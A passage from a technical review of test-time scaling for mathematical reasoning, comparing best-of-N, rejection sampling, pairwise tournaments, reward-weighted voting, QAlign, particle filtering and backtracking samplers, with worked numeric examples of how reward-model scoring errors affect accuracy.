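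The proposed remedy is early stopping, which needs no labels. As the solutions arrive, the method fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right solutions. Once it has at least 32 samples, it stops if the lower group has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples so far. With 8,192 samples planned, it used 21 to 32 percent fewer with almost no loss in overall accuracy, and with the Allen AI model accuracy rose by 0.7 points. On the hacked problems, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Stopping at 32 samples would have done better on those problems, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

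The method also depends on assumptions that often fail. For wrong solutions to MATH problems, a statistical test accepted a Gaussian distribution of scores in 45 percent of cases with one reward model but only 5 percent with another. In 11 percent of all cases, wrong solutions had the higher mean score, so the method would treat them as right.

These results are indirect evidence about reward models trained on checked answers, because the Skywork models learned from curated preference data. A reward model trained on right-wrong pairs may behave very differently at the highest scores, for better or worse.

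### Tail calibration

Gui and colleagues reach a similar theory from a different starting point. They treat a score as the true quality plus an error, so an extremely high score means either a very good solution or a very large error. If the errors are Gaussian with the same spread for all solutions, very large ones are so rare that high scores still partly reflect quality, and accuracy keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are more common, so extreme scores eventually become unrelated to quality and accuracy returns to that of a single random sample. If errors are more widely spread for bad solutions than for good ones, which corresponds to the condition σw > σc, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N less accurate than random choice.

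Their experiments on real solutions found much less harm than the theory allows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the solution, accuracy did not decline by a statistically reliable amount as the number of samples grew. The one clear decline came when a Tulu reward model received MATH-500 solutions without their questions. Accuracy then peaked at 4 samples and was 6 points lower at 256. It didn't reliably decline when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the decline.

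They then tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 solutions per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of solutions were right less often than the whole sample. All six were on a programming task and none on MATH. The Eurus-RM-7B reward model, for example, did best with 2 samples and did 5.9 points worse with 32.

The study also weakens the claim that average accuracy is a poor guide. Gui and colleagues tested how well two measures predict that a smaller N would help on fresh data. The share of right solutions near the top of the ranking had an AUROC of 0.98, and ordinary pairwise accuracy had 0.97. The difference is well within the margin of error, partly because a smaller N helped in only nine of the 130 cases. The two measures can diverge, as the example with a wrong top 1 percent shows, but they rarely did in these data.

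The two studies are compatible. Yano and colleagues found that most problems met the conditions for a decline, but average accuracy still rose, and the worst losses came with thousands of samples. Gui and colleagues measured averages over problems and stopped at 256 samples on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and at 32 on the public tasks.

### What the error curve implies

Instead of taking the top solution from a fixed sample, a system can draw solutions until one scores above a threshold. This is rejection sampling. At any threshold, the reward model acts as a checker with error rates ρ+ and ρ−, and the share of accepted solutions that are right is

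p(1 − ρ−) / [p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+]

Raising the threshold makes the system reject more solutions, both right and wrong. The ROC curve plots the share of right solutions accepted, 1 − ρ−, against the share of wrong ones accepted, ρ+, at every threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, covers all thresholds, but when the threshold is very high, only the start of the curve matters. The share of accepted solutions that are right then depends on how many times more likely a right solution is than a wrong one to score above the threshold. If 10 percent of all solutions are right (p = 0.1), half of the accepted solutions are right when this ratio is 9, and 90 percent are right when it is 81.

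*ROC-n-reroll*, by Dorner, Chen and colleagues, proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling on each problem. Dorner and colleagues show that the two methods reach the same accuracy given unlimited computation, but that rejection sampling does better at any fixed amount. They also prove that one generally can't predict results with a lot of computation from results with a little, and they confirm the theory on GSM8K and MATH500 with Qwen and Llama models. Two curves can have the same area under them but start with very different slopes, so neither a benchmark score nor accuracy that rises up to N = 64 is enough to predict accuracy at N = 10,000.

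*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the ROC curve and the language model's coverage, roughly how likely the model is to produce good solutions at all, together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

### The ceiling that false positives set

With a fixed threshold, or a checker that only accepts or rejects, resampling can raise accuracy only so far. In the earlier hard problem, a fifth of attempts are right, and the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong solutions (ρ+ = 0.05) and rejects 10 percent of right ones (ρ− = 0.10), so 82 percent of accepted solutions are right. A system that resamples until a solution is accepted can't exceed that accuracy, because an accepted solution is equally likely to be right however many attempts it took.

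The limit matters little when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the loss from false positives is at most N × ρ+. With four attempts at the hard problem, the system succeeds 52 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a checker with the same false negatives but no false positives. With 100 attempts, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent without false positives.

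Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling using two sets of short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted a program if it passed the tasks' original unit tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Weaker language models had more false positives among their accepted programs. For some of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

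They also found that programs accepted after more attempts were more often wrong. The chance of a false positive on any one task doesn't change, but easy tasks usually get an accepted program early, so the later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Suppose that half of a set of math problems are easy, with 80 percent of attempts right, and half are very hard, with 1 percent right. With the same error rates as before, 92 percent of the solutions accepted at the first attempt are right. If the system continues until it has an accepted solution to every problem, only 57 percent of the accepted solutions are right.

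To model cases where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they subtracted nothing for computation.

The argument for a ceiling also applies to mathematics, but the numbers don't transfer, because the original unit tests covered too few cases and accepted many wrong programs, whereas rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions. Stroebl and colleagues also distinguish accepting or rejecting a solution from ranking several by score. Best-of-N with a reward model has no such fixed ceiling, because every increase in N also raises the score needed to win. Whether the higher score helps depends on the ROC curve near the origin.

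### Comparing two solutions at a time

Another remedy is to have a model compare solutions in pairs instead of scoring them. In *PairJudge RM* (2025), a language model reads two math solutions together, reasons about whether each is correct, and advances one to the next round of a knockout tournament.

The first round is equivalent to best-of-2, so the earlier formula applies. If 10 percent of solutions are right and the right one wins 70 percent of mixed matches, 13.6 percent of the survivors are right. If that win rate holds, the share of right solutions rises every round and reaches 85 percent after ten rounds, which require 1,024 solutions. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such tournaments fail less and less often as computation grows, provided that the judge does better than chance at comparing a right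 solution with a wrong one.

A tournament decided by a reward model's scores would return the same solution as best-of-N, because the highest-scoring solution wins every match it plays. In the formula, q doesn't stay at 70 percent, because the wrong solutions that survive are increasingly those with extremely high scores. A tournament therefore helps only if comparing two solutions directly gives the judge information that separate scores don't, or if the judge's mistakes are partly random, so that an overrated solution eventually loses. If the judge consistently prefers a wrong solution to the others, that solution will still win.

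### Looking at the top of the score range

To find out whether current math reward models are in the harmful regime, researchers could measure Q directly. They would draw 10,000 solutions to each of several hundred new problems from a current language model, rank the solutions to each problem with a reward model trained on right-wrong pairs, and compare the share of right solutions in the top 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. If the share keeps rising, best-of-N should be safe up to about 1,000 samples. If it falls in the top 1 percent, accuracy would start to fall at about 100 samples. With 500 problems, even the top 0.1 percent contains 5,000 solutions, enough to detect a drop of a few percentage points. Researchers should report results for each problem as well as the average, since gains on some problems can hide large drops on others.

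The highest-scoring solutions marked wrong need a second check. A good reward model would give high scores to right solutions that the answer checker rejects because of their format, so these checker errors would collect at the top of the ranking and look like over-optimization. People would also have to read some of the highest-scoring solutions marked right, because human readers found a persistent gap between right answers and sound reasoning on AIME problems.

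To test whether label errors cause any decline, researchers could train three copies of the reward model on the same solutions: one with corrected labels, one with random errors, and one with an equal number of systematic false positives. If random errors average out, the first two copies should have score distributions with similar upper tails, and only the third should give its highest scores to wrong solutions.

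## Whether sampling in proportion to reward limits the damage

Best-of-N fails when a few wrong solutions have the highest scores, since a larger sample is more likely to include one. An alternative is to let a high score make a solution more likely without guaranteeing that it wins. The system samples from the reward-weighted distribution

π(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the language model writes solution y to problem x, r is the reward score, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system draws many solutions from this distribution and returns the most common final answer.

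The constant β determines how much the scores matter. An extra point of reward multiplies a solution's probability relative to other solutions by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. If β is very large, the scores have almost no effect and the method becomes majority voting. As β approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring solution.

Reinforcement learning has the same target distribution when it maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula also works with Bradley-Terry scores, which have no common zero point across problems. Adding a constant to every score for one problem multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

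### Weighted voting with independent samples

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Weighted majority voting avoids the calculation by drawing ordinary samples from the language model and weighting each one's vote by exp(r/β). Some versions use the raw score as the weight instead. Suppose two attempts at the kennel problem reach 147 with scores of 1.2 and 0.9, and three reach 49 with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Majority voting returns 49, but with β = 1 the weighted totals are 5.8 for 147 and 3.1 for 49, so weighted voting returns 147.

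The samples still come from the unmodified language model, so they may include only a few high-scoring solutions, which then determine the result of the vote. If scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective size of a weighted sample is its actual size multiplied by exp(−σ²/β²). That factor is 37 percent when σ = β but under 2 percent when σ = 2β. At σ = 2β, weighted voting behaves much like best-of-N unless the sample is very large.

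### How QAlign takes a step

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, builds a chain of solutions that moves towards the reward-weighted distribution. It starts with one ordinary sample and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current solution, with every token equally likely.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the language model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new solution with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length / new length)}. Otherwise, keep the current solution and count it again.

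Suppose the current solution has 200 tokens and a score of 2, and the new one has 160 tokens and a score of 1. With β = 1, the chain accepts the new solution with probability exp(−1) × 200/160 = 0.368 × 1.25, or about 0.46, even though it scores lower. It would always accept the reverse move.

The rule leaves out the language model's probabilities because the model wrote the new ending, so likely endings already come up more often. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since any one position is less likely to be chosen in a longer solution. QAlign therefore needs only the model's text and a reward score, so a developer could run it on a closed model through that model's public interface.

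Each step rewrites half of the solution on average, so a chain generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent samples. But the steps have to run one after another, and neighbouring solutions share their openings. If the first mistake in a 200-token solution is at token 20, only a tenth of the possible cuts come early enough to remove it. The chain may need many steps to remove an early mistake, and it produces fewer distinct solutions than you would expect from its length.

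### Results on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic

Faria and Smith trained their reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on checked answers. They used the same Llama model to write the solutions, up to 4,096 per problem. They set β = 1 because, with that setting, about half of the proposed solutions were accepted in a trial with 128 GSM8K training samples.

On GSM8K, majority voting improved at first but soon levelled off. Best-of-N overtook QAlign for a while, but its error rate eventually began to rise. Weighted voting did well up to about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per problem, roughly enough to generate a few hundred solutions, and then fell behind. QAlign's error rate kept falling over the whole range of compute.

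The second test used problems from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All four methods did worse on these problems than on GSM8K. Best-of-N and weighted voting dropped the most and did worse than majority voting. QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match majority voting, so the reward model did not improve on majority voting on this dataset. According to the QAlign paper's abstract, however, the method consistently outperforms majority voting on both datasets.

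Faria and Smith think the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K, which would hurt the methods that rely on its scores but not majority voting. This is plausible, because reward models easily pick up surface features. Faria and Smith also cite accuracy drops of up to 65 percent on GSM-Symbolic as evidence that it is hard, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found those drops on a separate dataset, GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant statements to the questions. They describe the drop on GSM-Symbolic itself as negligible for Llama3-8b, an earlier model of similar size.

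The language model may also have contributed to the problem. Faria and Smith report that QAlign improved on a single sample by 98 percent on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 35 percent on GSM8K. These are relative gains, so a single sample on GSM-Symbolic can't have been right more than about half the time. The fewer right solutions there are, the more wrong ones the reward model has to reject. Mirzadeh and colleagues used eight worked examples and always took the model's most likely next token, while Faria and Smith sampled more randomly, which may explain why Faria and Smith's Llama model did so much worse. Still, majority voting beat both best-of-N and weighted voting, which shows that the reward model's scores were misleading.

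QAlign's advantage over weighted voting needs a different explanation, because with unlimited samples both methods vote over the same distribution, so any scoring error that misleads one must eventually mislead the other. One possible reason is that a few very high scores can dominate a weighted vote, while every position in QAlign's chain counts equally. Another is that a chain that hasn't converged stays closer to the original language model, which would protect it from a bad reward model, though less so as the chain got longer.

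### Results with a general reward model

Faria and Smith also tested a reward model trained on general preference data instead of checked math answers. This reward model, from the open Tülu 3 family, scored solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. They compared the results with majority voting by a version of that 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on about 271,000 preference pairs. The table shows percent accuracy with 1,024 samples. The last column also includes tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

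| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 74.3 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Majority voting | 86.3 | 49.4 | 62.3 |
| Weighted voting | 85.2 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 87.8 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| Majority voting by the preference-trained model | 87.9 | 55.8 | 65.6 |

The best evidence for QAlign comes from MATH500, where best-of-N scored 18 points below majority voting and QAlign, using the same reward model, scored almost 9 points above it. The reward model's scores must therefore have contained useful information that best-of-N lost by relying on them too heavily. QAlign's lead over the preference-trained model is less impressive, because it comes from MATH500 and the truthfulness test, and QAlign was slightly behind on the other three tests.

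Best-of-N performance also began to decline at a smaller sample size than in the GSM8K experiment. This is consistent with checked answers producing a better reward model for mathematics than general preferences do, but the two experiments also used different language models, so the labels may not explain the difference.

### How large a scoring error the vote can survive

In a 2025 blog post about QAlign, Faria describes the reward model as a guide for sampling rather than a target to maximize. How much protection this offers depends on the size of the error. Suppose that 60 percent of a model's solutions to a problem are right and score 1, while 40 percent share one wrong answer and score 1.2. With β = 1, the right answer's weight is 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63 and the wrong answer's is 0.4 × e^1.2 = 1.33. The right answer gets 55 percent of the vote and wins. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer whenever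 the sample includes it, which happens 98 percent of the time with eight samples.

If the wrong solutions score 2 instead, their weight rises to 2.96 and the right answer's share drops to 36 percent. Both methods then fail, and more computation only makes the sampler more certain of the wrong answer. In general, the vote picks the right answer if

r_wrong − r_right < β × log(share right / share wrong)

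In this example the limit is 0.41 points at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 0.5, so the first case would be nearly tied at the smaller β. If the wrong solutions are split evenly among four answers, each has a 10 percent share, and the limit at β = 1 rises to 1.79 points. The vote is therefore most vulnerable to a common mistake that the reward model also overrates. When the right answer is in the minority, the limit is negative, and the vote succeeds only if the reward model scores the right answer higher by enough to make up the difference.

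Real scores vary within each group. Faria and Smith show that if two groups have Gaussian scores, the reward-weighted distribution multiplies each group's weight by exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. The table applies this to the earlier best-of-N example, in which half of the solutions are right. The right solutions score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for right solutions and 1.5 for wrong ones.

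| β | Share of right solutions after weighting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 2% |

If the wrong solutions all share one answer, a large enough vote is right for any β above 0.42 and wrong for any β below it. Best-of-N has no such setting, because N itself determines how hard it pushes. Under strong assumptions, Faria and Smith show that best-of-N behaves roughly like the reward-weighted distribution with

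β*(N) = σ / [√(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N))]

With σ = 1, the effective β is 0.42 at 100 samples and 0.28 at 4,096. (For a mixture, N and σ refer to the group with the larger spread.) Drawing more samples thus lowers the effective β, while running QAlign for more steps leaves it unchanged. QAlign holds constant how strongly the system optimizes the reward, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward.

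Random label errors shrink the score gap, which mainly makes such a sampler favor right solutions too weakly. At β = 1, the weighting raises the odds of a right solution ninefold when 10 percent of the training pairs are reversed, but only 2.3 times when 30 percent are. If a quarter of solutions are right to begin with, their share rises to 75 percent in the first case but only 44 percent in the second. A smaller β can make up for the smaller gap. Tuning β to a fixed acceptance rate partly does this, because the rate depends on how widely the scores vary relative to β. No choice of β helps if the reward model consistently scores wrong solutions in a certain format above right ones.

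### Calibrating the votes with known answers

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out what each vote should be worth if the score distributions were known. For a solution with score s, the best weight is

w = log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here q is the share of the language model's solutions that are right, and m is the number of different answers. With q = 0.5 and m = 5, the second term is 1.39. If a score is ten times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, the first term is −2.30, so a solution with that score gets a vote of −0.92, which counts against its own answer. A weight of exp(r/β), however, is always positive, so an answer can still win if enough bad solutions share it.

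They tested 35 combinations of five language models and seven process reward models. The best weights varied greatly between combinations and were often negative for low scores. A simple weighting, which subtracts a threshold from a rescaled score, matched voting with raw scores using 37 percent of the computation on MATH and 21 percent on MATH500. They set the threshold using 1,000 problems with known answers for MATH and 100 for MATH500.

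This method partly corrects the reward, because it uses labelled problems to check what the scores mean. A version that estimates the whole score distribution could even give less weight to the highest-scoring answers, if the labelled problems included enough of these answers to show that they were usually wrong. But the formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely. Common mistakes violate that assumption, and they are also the main threat to a vote.

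Voting with a verifier can help even with only two solutions. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports that, with two solutions from a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, weighted voting reaches 72.7 percent accuracy on MATH500, compared with 70.0 percent for majority voting. Majority voting can't break the tie when the two answers differ.

*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) later tested an accept-or-reject step like QAlign's, also with small budgets. Ten steps raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, from 70.5 to 73.2 percent. On the more general MMStar, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 64.2 percent after eight steps and was 64.0 percent after ten. These chains are too short to show whether accuracy holds up over thousands of steps.

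### Resampling partial solutions

QAlign scores only complete solutions. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) adapts particle filtering to language models, using a process reward model to score solutions while they are still being written. The system begins many solutions, or particles, at once. After each step, it scores them all and draws a new set of the same size, with replacement, giving a particle with score w a chance proportional to exp(w). Some particles are copied several times and others disappear. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the chances are 44, 32 and 24 percent for each draw, whereas a search that kept only the highest-scoring particle would always pick the first.

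Puri and colleagues argue that sampling should be safer than search because errors in the scores affect the single best solution more than they affect the broad set of likely ones. They compared sampling and search on MATH500 with a budget of 64 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model. Weighted best-of-N is weighted voting with raw scores, and the tree search explores several separate branches in parallel.

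| Language model | Single answer | Best-of-N | Weighted best-of-N | Tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering did best with all four models, although its lead over tree search was 2 points or less with the Qwen models. It was also ahead on AIME 2024, but only by one or two of the 30 problems. The comparison doesn't include majority voting, so it can't show how much the reward model added to a plain vote. It also doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because weighted best-of-N scored whole solutions while particle filtering used scores during generation.

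Small differences in score compound over many steps. If one line of reasoning scores 0.6 higher than another at each of ten steps, its expected number of copies grows about 400 times as much (e⁶). *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) identifies this as a weakness when the process reward model is overconfident, because the particles soon become copies of the few that scored well early. The paper adds a step that keeps them more varied. Without enough variety, an early scoring error can permanently remove every valid line of reasoning.

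In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025), a small model proposes steps and a larger one replaces those with low adjusted scores. The paper includes one MATH500 example in which the scores identified a wrong step and another in which they were misleading.

### Backtracking from a bad step

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in step scores can add up to a large one. In their example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and every string without a c is equally good. The step scores are correct except that they overrate any partial string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a sampler that never backtracks chooses a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. This bias is hard to notice in strings of 100 letters, where it raises the average count of a's by only half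 a standard deviation. In strings of 10,000 letters, it raises the average by almost five standard deviations, so the sampler's typical output would be very rare under the correct distribution.

The method, VGB, can delete steps as well as add them. At each point, it stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the language model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer text. The chance of deleting the latest step is proportional to the estimated value of the current text. The sampler therefore adds an overrated step too often, but the same inflated value also makes it delete that step more often, and the two effects cancel in the long run.

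VGB provably reaches the correct distribution if every intermediate estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final reward is exact. The number of moves it needs grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. Rohatgi and colleagues show that VGB can't be guaranteed to reach the correct distribution if the final reward isn't exact. They also prove that, under a weaker condition on the average error, VGB still doesn't make typical good outputs too rare.

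On artificial tasks, strings of brackets and short Python test cases, VGB usually matched the correct distribution better than samplers that never backtrack, but it used more computation. It wasn't tested on mathematics. On math problems without reference answers, a learned score would have to replace the exact final reward.

The three samplers would therefore handle the same mistake differently. Suppose a solution to the kennel problem states that two Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 5 kg a day, and a process reward model overrates that step. Particle filtering may copy this solution until no correct one is left. VGB can backtrack and replace the step, and QAlign never uses the step's score. The finished solution gives an answer of 140 kg a week. If the final reward model also overrates that solution by enough for its answer to win the vote, VGB and QAlign will both return 140.
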